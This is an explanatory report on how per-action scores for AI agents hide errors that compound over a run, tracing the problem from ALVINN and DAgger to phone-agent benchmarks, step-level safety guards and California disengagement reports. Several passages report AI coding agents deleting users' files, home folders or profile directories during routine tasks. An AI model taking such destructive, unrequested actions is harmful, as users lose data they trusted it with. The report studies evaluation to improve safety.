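# Why scoring an agent's actions one at a time hides failures that build up over a run

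## What a per-action score leaves out

An AI agent carries out a task, such as writing software, operating a phone or managing files, through a series of actions, and sees the result of each one before choosing the next. Testers often score agents the way they score classifiers, which are programs that sort single items such as photographs or emails into categories. They show the agent many recorded situations, check each action it chooses against a correct one, and report the average score. This method is inexpensive and easy to repeat, but in use each action changes what the agent sees next, so an agent with a high average can still finish many of its tasks badly. Engineers ran into this problem in the late 1980s with programs that learned to drive, and it has come back with agents built on large language models.

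### The terms, with a filing assistant as the example

Suppose a user asks an assistant to tidy a file store by sorting loose documents into folders by year. The assistant lists the contents, creates a folder, moves a file, reads the system's reply, and continues until it reports that the job is done. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose each action from what it has observed so far. A *run* (often called a "trajectory" or "episode" in papers) is the complete sequence of observations and actions, from the request to the final report. The *horizon*, written T, is the number of actions in a run. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats the horizon as a property of the task, regardless of which system attempts it. It also separates the policy from the *harness*, the surrounding software that executes commands, stores notes and retries after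 failures. The same model can finish longer tasks in a better harness, but scoring the model's choices individually cannot measure this improvement.

The *expert* is the human or stronger model whose choices count as correct, here perhaps an experienced archivist. The *per-action error*, written ε, is the share of single decisions that are wrong, averaged over a stated set of situations. The set matters because an error of 1% on situations from the archivist's own sessions does not imply an error of 1% on situations from the assistant's sessions, or the reverse.

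### Why a test score works for a classifier

Statisticians call examples independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., when every example comes from the same source and no example influences another. The emails a spam filter sorts roughly meet this definition, since misjudging one message does not change the next one to arrive. If the filter misclassifies 1% of 10,000 test emails, its owner can expect it to misclassify about 1% of next month's mail, as long as the mail stays similar. The standard error of that estimate is about 0.1 percentage points.

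The filing assistant breaks the assumption with its first mistake. Once it has put a 2023 invoice into the 2022 folder, every later listing shows a store with a misplaced invoice. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) make the general point in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a learner's predictions affect its own future inputs. They therefore distinguish the situations that arise when the expert acts from those that arise when the learned policy acts. A test on the expert's recordings measures ε over the expert's situations, but the user's results depend on ε over the policy's situations. For a spam filter, both sets contain the same emails. An agent's mistakes can make the two sets differ, and in the worst case the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the horizon.

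### Two meanings of "correct"

Testers use per-action scores in two ways. One is to check whether the agent chose the action an expert would. *DigiData* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test, built at Meta for agents that operate Android phones. The agent receives a goal and one screenshot from a human demonstration, and proposes an action. The action counts as correct if it is the same type as the human's and has nearly the same details. For example, a tap must land within a set distance of the human's tap. The average of these scores is the agent's "step accuracy".

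The other job is to grade a safety classifier, often called a guard, which labels each action acceptable or not before the agent carries it out. *ToolSafe* (2026) defines such a guard as a function of the proposed action, the history of earlier actions and observations, the user's request and, where available, the tool descriptions. The score here measures the accuracy of the guard's labels, not the agent's skill. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small guard that labels an average of 84.8% of actions correctly across two benchmarks, with 95.7% on one and 73.8% on the other.

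Errors have different consequences in the two cases. If the archivist creates all the folders first and the assistant creates them as it goes, a strict comparison counts several errors that harm no one. A guard's error can let the assistant delete a folder. Unsafe actions are also rare in ordinary use, so a lax guard can score well. If one action in a hundred is unsafe, a guard that approves everything is 99% accurate. Zheng and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the general-purpose model from which they built StepGuard, comes close to this. It labelled 98.9% of safe examples correctly but caught only 22.2% of the unsafe ones, so its overall accuracy depends mainly on the proportion of unsafe examples in the benchmark.

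A per-action score is an average over single actions, so it leaves out how errors accumulate over a run, how the agent's own errors change the situations it faces, and any harm that comes from a combination of actions.

### Accumulation

If the assistant gets each action wrong with probability ε, errors are independent, and no later action repairs an earlier one, then a run of T actions is free of errors with probability (1 − ε)^T. With a 1% error rate and 100 actions, this is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so nearly two runs in three contain at least one error even though the assistant gets 99% of its actions right.

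| Per-action error | Clean runs, 10 actions | Clean runs, 100 actions | Clean runs, 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

When the error rate ε is small, the result depends almost entirely on ε times the number of steps T, so a task ten times as long needs one-tenth the error rate for the same result. The formula assumes a constant *hazard rate*, meaning that the chance of failing at the next step, given no failure so far, stays the same throughout the run.

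A second assistant might make no mistakes in 98% of its runs but get half of its 100 actions wrong in the other 2%, perhaps because it has misread which folder it is working in. Its per-action error is 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%, the same as the first assistant's. A tester who put that 1% into the formula would predict about thirty times as many spoiled runs as actually occur. The tester would also badly underestimate the number of errors in each spoiled run, which is 50, compared with an average of 1.6 for the first assistant.

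In runs of 100 steps, a per-action error rate of 1% could mean that every run contains exactly one error, or that 1% of runs go wrong at every step and the other 99% are clean. In general, if the error rate is ε and each run has T steps, the share of runs with at least one error can be anywhere from ε to Tε, capped at 100%. Assuming that errors are independent gives one estimate within that range, which can be too high or too low.

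Clustered errors also make the test less reliable. Recording 100 runs of the second assistant yields 10,000 scored actions, but because the bad actions arrive in batches, the standard error of the average is 0.7 percentage points, seven times what it would be if the errors were i.i.d. There is a 13% chance that the test finds no errors in any of the 100 runs.

Which assistant is safer depends on how much damage a mistake can do. The first is preferable if a single wrong action can only misplace a document while fifty can scramble the whole store, but the second is preferable if any one mistake might erase something for good. The damage can also depend on things unrelated to the agent, such as backups. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that in November 2026, William Baude of the University of Chicago lost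 his syllabus and a year of lecture notes to an agent doing a clerical task. He recovered them because Dropbox had copies.

Counting unsafe runs instead of unsafe actions solves part of this problem. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) treats a run as unsafe if at least one executed action violates a safety criterion, and ignores actions that the agent only proposed or that a safeguard blocked. The share of unsafe runs is the *run-level violation rate*. If every error were a violation, this rate would be 63% for the first assistant and 2% for the second, a difference that the per-action average hides completely. The rate still doesn't measure severity, since a run with one violation counts the same as a run with fifty.

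### Errors that change the situation

An assistant's own mistakes can raise its error rate, which this report has so far treated as fixed. This happens through *distribution shift*, the difference between the situations in the training or test data and those the agent reaches by its own actions. The archivist does not misspell folder names, so the recordings contain no store with two folders for the same year, one of them misspelled. If the assistant creates such a folder, every later listing shows a situation the test did not cover, and the score does not predict what the assistant will do.

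Suppose the first assistant still errs on 1% of actions while the run is clean, but on 20% after its first mistake. A test on the archivist's recordings would still measure a 1% error rate, and 37% of runs would still be clean, but the average run would contain about eight errors instead of one. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) cites mixed findings on whether language models behave this way: task success falls with the number of steps roughly as a constant reliability would predict, yet errors become more likely when earlier mistakes remain in the context.

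The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* describes a failure that product manager Anuraag Gupta reported in July 2025. Google's command-line coding assistant issued a command to create a folder, the command failed, and the assistant continued as though the folder existed. It then issued commands to move files there, which overwrote all but one of them. Moving a file to a folder that does not exist can simply rename the file, which would explain why each one replaced the last. Attempts to undo the damage failed. A test that scored each action against a recording in which an expert had already created the folder would have marked the same move commands correct.

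An agent's attempt to fix a mistake can do more damage than the mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* relays a user's account from August 2026. The agent concluded that it had put a backup in the wrong place, tried to remove the stray copy, and erased the user's profile folder instead.

### Harm in a combination of actions

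Whether an action does harm can also depend on an earlier action that was unobjectionable on its own. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux on why GPT-5.6, working in the coding tool Codex, deleted some users' files. Most of the cases occurred when the model had full access to the machine and no protective sandbox. The model tried to set up a temporary directory by redefining HOME, the system variable that holds the location of the user's folder, and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. Both redefining variables and deleting temporary directories are routine in programming. But a command to delete whatever HOME points to removes a temporary directory if the redefinition has taken effect, and the user's own files if it has not. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) makes the general point that individually plausible actions can add up to an unsafe outcome, so judging each step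 in isolation is not enough.

A guard of the kind that *ToolSafe* defines receives the history along with the proposed action, so it could in principle stop the deletion because of what came before. Averaging is the bigger problem. The action that completes a harmful sequence is one label among hundreds, so a guard can miss every such action and still score well. Zheng and colleagues list longer workflows among the settings their evaluation does not fully cover.

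### Offline and closed-loop evaluation

In *offline evaluation*, also called open-loop evaluation, the tester scores the agent's choices on recorded situations and never carries them out. If the filing assistant picks the wrong folder, the next question still shows the store as the archivist left it, without the mistake. *OpenCUA* (2025), which introduces a family of agents for desktop computers, gives practical reasons for testing offline. Live tests need expensive set-ups, run slowly, are hard to reproduce, and give one noisy score per task, whereas a recording allows a score at every step. Its offline benchmark accepts several actions at each step because more than one is usually sensible. Stricter matching can make an agent look worse than it is. *ElderBench* (2026), a test of phone agents for older adults, requires each offline action to match an approved path, and gives this as a possible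 reason for its lower offline scores.

In *closed-loop evaluation*, the tester lets the agent act and scores what happens over the run. The resulting data are *on-policy*, meaning they come from situations the agent's own actions led to. Sun and colleagues had human operators prepare each phone so that the goal made sense (an item must exist before an agent can delete it), start the agent, watch it, and judge at the end whether it had succeeded. The operators also stopped about 0.5% of runs for unsafe actions, mostly granting permissions without the user's consent. For security tests, *AgentCanary* (2026) adds a record of file changes and network traffic, because noting only that the agent used a tool leaves out the reasoning before the call and the call's effect.

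Sun and colleagues scored agents on both single steps and whole tasks, using the same goals, and the two measures did not agree well. Two of their agents had the same step accuracy, 70.7%, but completed 44.3% and 42.1% of tasks. That gap is small, though repeated tests of the first agent varied by only about 0.4 points. Another comparison showed a larger discrepancy. The general-purpose model Qwen2.5-VL matched the human action 49.2% of the time and completed 39.2% of tasks, while their smallest trained agent matched it 67.6% of the time and completed only 35.0%. This is probably because the trained agent had learned the demonstrators' habits, while Qwen2.5-VL often completed tasks by routes that the step scoring marked wrong.

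The formula for independent errors does no better on these agents. Goals in the DigiData collection take a human about nine steps. If the test goals are similar in length, 70.7% accuracy per step with no recovery implies that about 4% of runs succeed, but the actual rate was ten times that. Many of the steps scored as wrong must have been harmless or corrected by the agent later. *UItron* (2025) also reports that its phone agent scored consistently higher in live tests than in offline tests, where one failed step fails the whole task.

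A guard's per-action score can also be a poor guide to its effect on whole runs. StepGuard labelled 78.4% of safe examples correctly in one set of offline tests. If its errors were independent, only about 9% of runs with ten safe actions would avoid a false alarm, and the guard would be nearly unusable. But when Zheng and colleagues used it to guard a working agent on two tool-use benchmarks, completion of ordinary tasks fell by only 2.8 percentage points on average. On a third benchmark, built around harmful requests, completion of the benign tasks fell from 70.9% to 52.8%.

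Step scores still have some use. *OpenCUA* found that offline step success rises together with live task success when the agent may take at most 15 actions, and that the two tests rank agents in mostly the same order. Live success rises steeply with step success: Qwen2.5-VL-72B got 67.0% of steps right and completed 4.4% of the live tasks, while OpenCUA-32B got 79.1% right and completed 29.7%. *OpenCUA* attributes the agreement between the tests partly to the short limit. An agent with more steps has more chance to notice and repair its own mistakes, and a first-choice score on recorded steps does not measure that skill.

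## 1989–2011: Imitation learning, growing errors and DAgger

From the start, work on learned driving raised the question of how to correct a system's errors. In *ALVINN* (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), Pomerleau (1989) described a small neural network that steered the Navlab, a Chevrolet van that Carnegie Mellon University used to test autonomous driving. The network took in a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and a coarse laser range image. Its output was a row of 45 units representing steering directions from sharp left to sharp right.

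Pomerleau trained the first version on artificial road scenes rather than on a human's driving, because he thought it would be too difficult to collect real images of enough different roads. He wrote a program that drew 1,200 scenes and paired each with the turn that would bring the van to the centre of the road. When he tested the network on new artificial images, it chose a direction within two units of the correct one about 90% of the time. In a second test, which he considered more informative, the network steered along a simulated road that scrolled as it drove, and it covered several miles without leaving the road. Finally, it drove the real van along a 400-metre path through campus woodland, at half a metre per second in sunny weather.

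The 90% score made the network look worse than it was. If a tenth of the choices were off by more than two units and nothing made up for them, the chance of even 100 good choices in a row would be below one in 30,000. The van still drove cleanly for miles because the network could correct its errors. One poor choice moved the van only slightly, and the next image showed it a little off centre. The network had been trained on such images, because the program varied the van's position on the road.

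### Good driving contains no recoveries

A workstation needed about six hours to draw the artificial scenes, and a network trained on scenes with gentle curves had trouble with a sharp curve on a real road. Multi-lane roads would have required a far more complicated drawing program. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau therefore switched to behavioral cloning, in which a policy is trained by supervised learning on recorded expert actions. A person drove the van, and the network learned to predict the person's steering from the current camera image.

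This made the data realistic but removed examples of recovering from mistakes. A competent driver keeps the van in the centre of the road, so the recordings never show the view from near the edge or how to steer back. When the network drives by itself, it will sometimes stray and have no example to follow. Pomerleau had warned in the 1989 report that a network learning from a human would also need training examples of returning to the centre after a mistake.

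He solved this by inventing the missing examples. Software shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 25 centimetres, to show what the camera would have seen from up to 1.75 metres off course. It moved nearby parts of the image more than distant ones to keep the perspective right, and changed the steering label for each new image to allow for the displacement. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes another version, which also rotated the images by up to six degrees. In this version, the new label was the direction that would take the van from the invented position to the point the driver had been heading for.

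A second problem was that a long straight road produced so many similar training images that the network could forget how to take a curve. Pomerleau kept a store of 200 examples and replaced only 15 at a time, choosing most of the replacements to preserve variety. With both measures, the network learned a road in about five minutes while a person drove at about 4 miles per hour. It could then drive at 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, for up to half a mile.

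The method depends on knowing in advance what the mistakes will look like and how to correct each one. For a van on a road, simple geometry provides both. No similar formula can turn a listing of a tidy file store into a realistic listing of one that an assistant has muddled, and also give the correct next command. Shifted images also cannot supply other things missing from the recordings. On one poorly defined dirt road, the network learned to steer by a ditch on its right. It drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side on the way back, when the ditch was on its left.

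### How the extra cost can grow with the square of the horizon

Pomerleau had dealt with the problem in practice without measuring how bad it could get. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a limit in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and a cloned policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations the expert meets. Over a run of T steps, the policy's expected total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

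The result follows from asking when the first error happens and how many steps remain after it.

1. Until its first error, the policy does exactly what the expert would do, so it meets the situations that the expert would meet. The offline score therefore applies up to that point. The chance that the first error comes at step t is at most ε_t, the policy's error rate on the situations that the expert meets at step t.
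2. After the first error, the offline score no longer applies. In the worst case, the policy pays the full cost of 1 at step t and at every later step, which makes T − t + 1 bad steps.
3. Multiplying each chance by the number of bad steps and adding up gives ε_1 × T + ε_2 × (T − 1) + … + ε_T × 1. No error can spoil more than T steps, and the error rates ε_1 to ε_T add up to Tε, because ε is their average. The total is therefore at most T × Tε, or T²ε.

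One factor of T comes from the number of steps where the first error can happen, and the other from the number of steps that error can spoil. If the error rate is the same at every step, an error has on average only about half the run left to spoil, so the total is closer to T²ε/2. *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL* (Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal, 2025), a set of notes from Bagnell's course at Carnegie Mellon, counts only the steps after the error and gets εT(T − 1)/2.

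In a run of 100 steps with an error rate of 0.1% per step, the chance of at least one error is about 9.5%. If the policy never gets back on course, a run with an error contains about 51 bad steps on average, so the expected number of bad steps over all runs is about 4.9. If the policy recovers immediately after every error, the expected number is 0.1. Both policies score 99.9% in an offline test on the expert's recordings.

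| Horizon (T) | Expected bad steps if errors are never undone | Expected bad steps if errors are undone at once | Upper limit, T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1 | 1,000 |

All rows use ε = 0.001. Lengthening the run from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the expected number of bad steps by about 89 for the policy that never recovers and by 10 for the one that recovers at once. From 100 to 1,000 steps, the number for the policy that never recovers grows by a little smaller factor, because by then most runs already contain an error and a second one does no further harm.

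Ross and colleagues point to two examples in which T²ε growth does occur, so the rate is not only a product of cautious mathematics. In one, which Kääriäinen published in 2006, a program predicts a sequence one output at a time. During training it always sees the correct previous output, but in use it sees its own, which may be wrong. Kääriäinen's formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes for T = 100 and ε = 0.001. The figure is slightly below 4.9, as one would expect if a second error sometimes cancels the first.

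Still, T²ε is an upper bound, and many tasks stay far below it. Between 2020 and 2025, theorists worked out more exactly when cloning does better, but one qualification was clear early on. *An Invitation to Imitation*, a chapter of the draft textbook *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, recommends reading one T as the number of steps over which a single mistake can spread, which may be much smaller than the length of the run. If each mistake spoils 20 steps and then fades, a run of 1,000 steps at the table's error rate has about 20 bad steps, compared with 368 in the table.

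### Training on the learner's own situations

Ross and Bagnell offered two remedies in 2010. Both let the learner (the policy in training) influence which situations the expert labels. In the simpler one, forward training, the engineer trains a separate policy for each step of the run. The first policy learns from the expert's opening actions. The engineer then runs that policy for one step, asks the expert what to do next, and trains the second policy on the answers. Each policy therefore learns from the situations that the earlier ones produce, including those caused by their mistakes. But a task of 1,000 steps needs 1,000 policies, and training cannot stop early.

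The other remedy, SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning), begins with the expert in full control and gradually replaces it with a random mixture of learned policies. It works for long tasks, but the finished agent picks one of its policies at random at every step, and some are worse than others.

A year later, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which produces a single policy. It works as follows.

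1. The expert performs the task. The engineer records the situations and the expert's actions, and trains a first policy on them.
2. The engineer runs the task again with mixed control. At each step, the expert's action takes effect with probability β, and the learner's action takes effect otherwise.
3. The expert labels every situation in these runs with the action it would have chosen, including the situations where the learner was in control.
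4. The engineer adds the new labels to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a fixed number of rounds, usually with a smaller β each time. The engineer keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

For the filing assistant, the third step would mean showing the archivist the assistant's own sessions. When the archivist reaches a listing with a misspelled duplicate folder, they might label it with a command to move the files and remove the extra folder. The archivist's own sessions never contain such a listing.

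The mixing in the second step is optional. A badly trained learner can wander into situations that a better one would never reach, and labels for those situations are of little use. Letting the expert take some actions keeps the early runs closer to the task. In the simplest version, the expert has full control in the first round and none afterwards. The theory requires only that the average of β over the rounds approaches zero.

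Keeping the old data also matters because without it, a policy could learn to recover from mistakes but forget how to do the ordinary parts of the task.

### The guarantee and what it depends on

The proof that DAgger works first shows that one of its policies makes few errors in the situations it reaches by itself. It then uses that per-action error to bound how badly that policy can perform over a whole run.

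The first part uses the theory of online learning, which studies a player who must choose a policy in every round before finding out its loss in that round. The player's *regret* is the difference between its average loss and the average loss of the best single policy, chosen with hindsight. A *no-regret* method is one whose regret shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. Under certain conditions, choosing the policy that would have done best over all the rounds so far is a no-regret method. Retraining on all the collected data does this.

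In round i of DAgger, the score is the error rate of policy i on the situations that policy i itself visits. Let ε_N be the lowest average error that any single policy of the chosen type could achieve over the situations from all N rounds, and let γ_N be the regret. Leaving aside the effect of the expert's share of control, the definition of regret gives

average over rounds of (error of policy i on its own situations) ≤ ε_N + γ_N.

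At least one of the N policies must do as well as the average or better, so its error rate on its own situations is at most ε_N + γ_N. γ_N goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. The expert's share of control adds another term, which also goes to zero as β falls. The guarantee covers the best policy in the series, which may not be the last.

For the second part, imagine that the learner acts for the first t steps of a run and the expert then takes over until the end. Compare this with a run in which the expert takes over one step earlier. The two differ only in who acts at step t. If the learner and the expert would choose the same action there, the costs are equal. If they would choose differently, the learner's choice adds at most some amount u to the total, counting everything the expert must then do to put things right. The chance of a different choice at step t is the learner's error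 rate at that step, on the situations that the learner has reached. Moving the handover from the start of the run to the end, one step at a time, adds up these differences and gives

extra cost of the learner over a run ≤ uTε.

The quantity u measures how hard it is for an expert to recover from one wrong action. It is small when the expert can get back on course within a few steps, however long the run is. It can be as large as T when nobody can undo the damage, and the limit is then T²ε again. Duisterhof and colleagues compare a walker on a flat field with one on a mountain ridge. Both may misplace one step in ten, but a bad step barely affects the first walker and can send the second over a cliff. For the filing assistant, moving an invoice to the wrong folder is like a misstep in the field, since one more command moves it back. Permanently deleting the only copy is like a misstep on the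 ridge, so the average error rate has to be extremely low for the limit to be reassuring.

Recoverability depends on what the *expert* could do after the mistake. If a learner gets stuck where an expert would escape, its failure counts toward ε and not u, because the learner keeps choosing wrong actions while it is stuck.

The ε in uTε therefore differs from the ε in T²ε. The cloning result uses the error rate on the expert's situations, while DAgger's uses the error rate on the situations that the learner reaches, which may be stranger and more varied. A simple policy may be unable to handle them all, so DAgger's ε may well be larger. In the example, the policy that never gets back on course has an error rate of 0.1% on the expert's situations and 4.9% on its own. If an expert could repair each of its errors immediately, u would be 1 and uTε would be 1 × 100 × 0.049 = 4.9 bad steps, the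 number calculated earlier.

Replacing T² with uT therefore doesn't always lower the limit on bad steps. With T = 100 and u = 5, DAgger's limit is lower than the cloning limit only if its error rate is less than 20 times the cloning error rate. If a cloned policy has a 0.1% error rate and DAgger's best policy has a 2% error rate on the situations it encounters in its own runs, both methods have a limit of 10 bad steps. The actual results could still differ, since both figures are upper limits.

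The proof requires the training loss to be strongly convex, which roughly means that it has a single lowest point and curves upwards everywhere around it. This can be true for linear models but is not true for neural networks in general. The proof also needs the number of rounds to grow in proportion to uT, or on the order of u²T² if each round has only a few runs. Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning says that the formal results cover only certain kinds of model, but reports that the method often works well outside them.

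The handover argument applies to any policy, however it was trained. A per-action score could therefore put an upper limit on the damage from errors over a whole run if it combined the error rate on the agent's own situations with an estimate of u. Both are harder to get than an offline score. Measuring the error rate requires an expert to label the agent's own runs, and estimating u requires knowing how much damage one wrong action can do.

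### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a reading task. In the first game, *Super Tux Kart*, the learner steered a kart at constant speed around a track floating in space, which the kart could fall off at any point. A human player supplied the correct steering. The learner was a linear formula that turned the colours of a shrunken screen image into a joystick position five times a second. Each round of training added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images.

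Behavioral cloning did not improve as the human drove more laps, because the laps were all very similar and contained no recoveries. SMILe still fell off the track about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger almost never fell off after five rounds, and never did after 15. In practice, it needed far fewer rounds than the proof would suggest for a lap of 1,000 steps.

The kart also shows that an offline test can miss a serious failure. Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning rules out two explanations for why the cloned driver failed. A linear formula was adequate, since DAgger used one too. The driver had not memorised its training images either, because its error on held-out recordings was close to its training error. The training had succeeded by the usual standards of supervised learning, yet the kart left the track three or four times per lap, and extra recordings did not fix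 this.

The second game was *Super Mario Bros.*, in which Mario runs and jumps through a stage full of enemies and gaps. The expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the outcome of every move. The learner saw only a simplified grid of the area around Mario and chose which of four buttons to press. Stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, and the score was the average distance Mario covered before dying, running out of time or finishing.

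The cloned policy often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped well before reaching one, so its recordings contained no examples of what to do when touching an obstacle. An agent in this position presses the wrong buttons at every remaining step, which is the worst case in the derivation of T²ε. More recordings from the planner did not help, but policies trained on the learner's own situations eventually learned to get unstuck. DAgger did better than SMILe and SEARN, an earlier method for predicting sequences.

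Even so, the best version of DAgger, which halved the planner's share of control in each round, covered an average of 3,030 units, about 71% of a stage. Giving the learner full control from the second round on produced an average of 2,980. The difference is small, and Ross and colleagues suggest that the learner with full control collected too many near-identical examples of Mario stuck in one place. When the planner sometimes took over, Mario moved on and the data became more varied.

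In the reading task, the learner identified about 6,600 handwritten words one letter at a time, using its guess at the previous letter to help with the next. A program that read each letter separately got 82% of letters right. Adding the previous letter, with the correct one always supplied during training, raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%. At its best settings, SEARN did about as well as DAgger. The gain is modest because a wrong guess changes only one letter of the learner's next input, while the image of the next character stays the same. Across the three tasks, DAgger helped most where the learner's actions changed its situation most.

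Ross and others later used DAgger to fly a small drone between trees. According to the textbook chapter, the drone avoided them almost as well as a human pilot. In many of its crashes, it dodged a tree, lost sight of it, and then hit it sideways while avoiding another. More labels of the same kind would not prevent these crashes. The policy needed a memory, because it reacted only to what the camera currently showed.

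### Objections to labelling and to letting the learner drive

Most practical objections to DAgger come from people who train physical robots with human experts. Humans find it hard to label actions when they are not in control. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that people steer well because they see and feel the effect of each movement. When the learner has full control, the human's steering has no effect. When control passes back and forth at random, the car seems to respond late, and the human may begin to overcorrect, in the way that a pilot's corrections can make an aircraft oscillate. The labels are then worse than the person's normal driving.

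Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020), in *Fighting Failures with FIRE*, make a similar complaint about labelling after the event. A person looking at a recorded situation may know that a robot arm should move left, but cannot easily tell how far, and gets no feedback on the answer. A computer program acting as the expert, like the planner in the Mario test, does not have these difficulties. The researchers who applied DAgger to language model agents in 2025 and 2026 could use a stronger model as the expert.

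The other main objection is that training can be unsafe, because DAgger collects its most useful data by letting a half-trained policy make mistakes. This is harmless in a racing game, where a kart that falls off the track is returned to the middle of it, but dangerous in a real car. Raising β gives the expert more control and reduces the danger, but the data then includes fewer situations caused by the learner's mistakes. At β = 1, the method is the same as behavioral cloning. Kelly and colleagues doubt that a satisfactory setting always exists, and finding one by trial and error on a real vehicle is expensive.

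One approach is to disturb the demonstrations while the expert keeps control. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to the commands of a human or program demonstrating a task. The robot drifts slightly off course, the expert corrects it, and the recording now contains a recovery. This serves the same purpose as Pomerleau's shifted images, but a real machine moves off course and the expert provides the correct response, so nobody has to calculate it.

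The noise has to resemble the mistakes that the trained robot will make, which nobody knows until training is finished. DART therefore estimates them in rounds. In each round, it trains a provisional policy on the data so far, measures how far that policy's actions differ from the expert's, sets the size and direction of the noise to match, and collects more demonstrations. It also scales the noise up or down using an estimate of the final policy's error.

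In simulated walking tasks, DART matched DAgger's final performance. On the most complex body, a humanoid, the noise lowered the expert's reward by only 5% during data collection, while the policies that DAgger ran earned 80% less than the expert. On a physical robot, that is roughly the difference between stumbling occasionally and falling repeatedly. Laskey and colleagues also had four people train a real robot to pick an object out of clutter, and DART performed 62% better on average than ordinary cloning.

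DART's noise brings no benefit if the learner has enough data and can copy the expert perfectly, because there are then no errors to prepare for. The analysis also assumes that the noise does not change how the expert behaves, which may not be true of people. Small disturbances lead only to situations near the expert's usual path, so a learner that misunderstands the task from the beginning will end up in situations that the noise never reaches.

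The other approach is to let the human decide when to take over. In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), the learner drives until the human judges that the car is in an unsafe situation. The human then takes the wheel, steers back to safety without interruption, and returns control by pressing a button. HG-DAgger adds only the human's actions during these recoveries to the training data. The human therefore has either full control or none, and the labels come from real driving.

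Kelly and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with DAgger and cloning on a two-lane road, where a car had to weave between stationary vehicles about 30 metres apart. All three methods started with the same policy, trained on 10,000 of the human's actions, and then received about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the others, as measured by collisions and departures from the road per metre. DAgger became erratic in the later rounds, when the learner had more control. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the wheel's delayed response had begun to spoil the human's labels, though they did not test this separately. The comparison used only eight arrangements of obstacles, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The team also trained and tested policies in a real car, with a safety driver on board and simulated obstacles.

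The method also produced a warning signal. The learner consisted of several networks, and Kelly and colleagues measured its uncertainty by how much the networks' outputs differed. They recorded this uncertainty each time the human took over, and used the average from the later takeovers as a threshold. They expected the finished policy to be at greater risk when its uncertainty was above that threshold.

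DAgger's guarantee depends partly on the expert giving an action for every situation the learner reaches, but a human who takes over labels only the situations they recognise as dangerous in time. If the human lets a small error pass, the training data contain no correction for it. Kelly and colleagues say takeovers are unsuitable wherever a person cannot recognise and react to danger quickly. Ablett and colleagues add that the human has to watch constantly, through an unknown number of runs, and may be exhausted before the policy is good enough.

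In their own system, FIRE, a second network helps the human watch for failures by learning to tell the expert's actions from the learner's. When several of the learner's actions in a row look unlike the expert's, the robot stops and asks the human whether it was about to fail. If so, the human takes control and demonstrates a correction. The system becomes less likely to stop after a false alarm and more likely to stop after a failure that the human had to catch. In tests on robot manipulation tasks, FIRE worked much better than cloning with the same amount of expert data. Ablett and colleagues limit the approach to slow tasks, in which the robot can stop and wait for an answer.

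## 2014–2026: Human takeovers of self-driving cars in California

DAgger's guarantee depends on how often a policy errs in situations its own actions lead to, which an offline test cannot measure. Self-driving cars on public roads reach such situations every day. From 2014 to 2026, California required companies testing these cars to report how often a human driver took over. According to Claims Journal (2020), this was still the only standardised measure of the technology available to the US public in 2020, although the companies had begun to question its value.

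### What companies had to report

The rule applied to companies with a permit from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test on public roads. Each year they reported the miles their cars had driven in automated mode and the number of *disengagements*, which occur when the automated mode ends and a human test driver takes over. Under the California Code of Regulations, a reporting year ran from 1 December to 30 November, and companies also had to describe the circumstances of disengagements, such as the type of road.

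In a disengagement, the software might detect a fault and hand over control, or the driver might dislike what the car was doing and take the wheel. The reporting rule could be read narrowly or broadly. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, in their 2018 study of the early reports, *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, took it to cover takeovers that involved a technology failure or the safe operation of the car and that required immediate manual control. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for its 2026 rules describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation of the automated mode, including precautionary and routine ones. A company using the narrower reading would report fewer disengagements than one using the broader reading, even if their cars drove equally well.

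Still, the disengagement count had an advantage over offline tests that score a car's vision software on recorded camera frames. A disengagement happens in whatever situation the car has driven itself into, and it reflects a failure of the whole car, whichever component was at fault.

The advantage is only partial, because the test driver also affects what the car encounters. If the driver takes over as the car leaves its lane, the software doesn't have to control the car outside the lane. The data therefore come from a mixture of human and software control, rather like the mixed runs in DAgger, and contain few of the situations that would follow a serious mistake.

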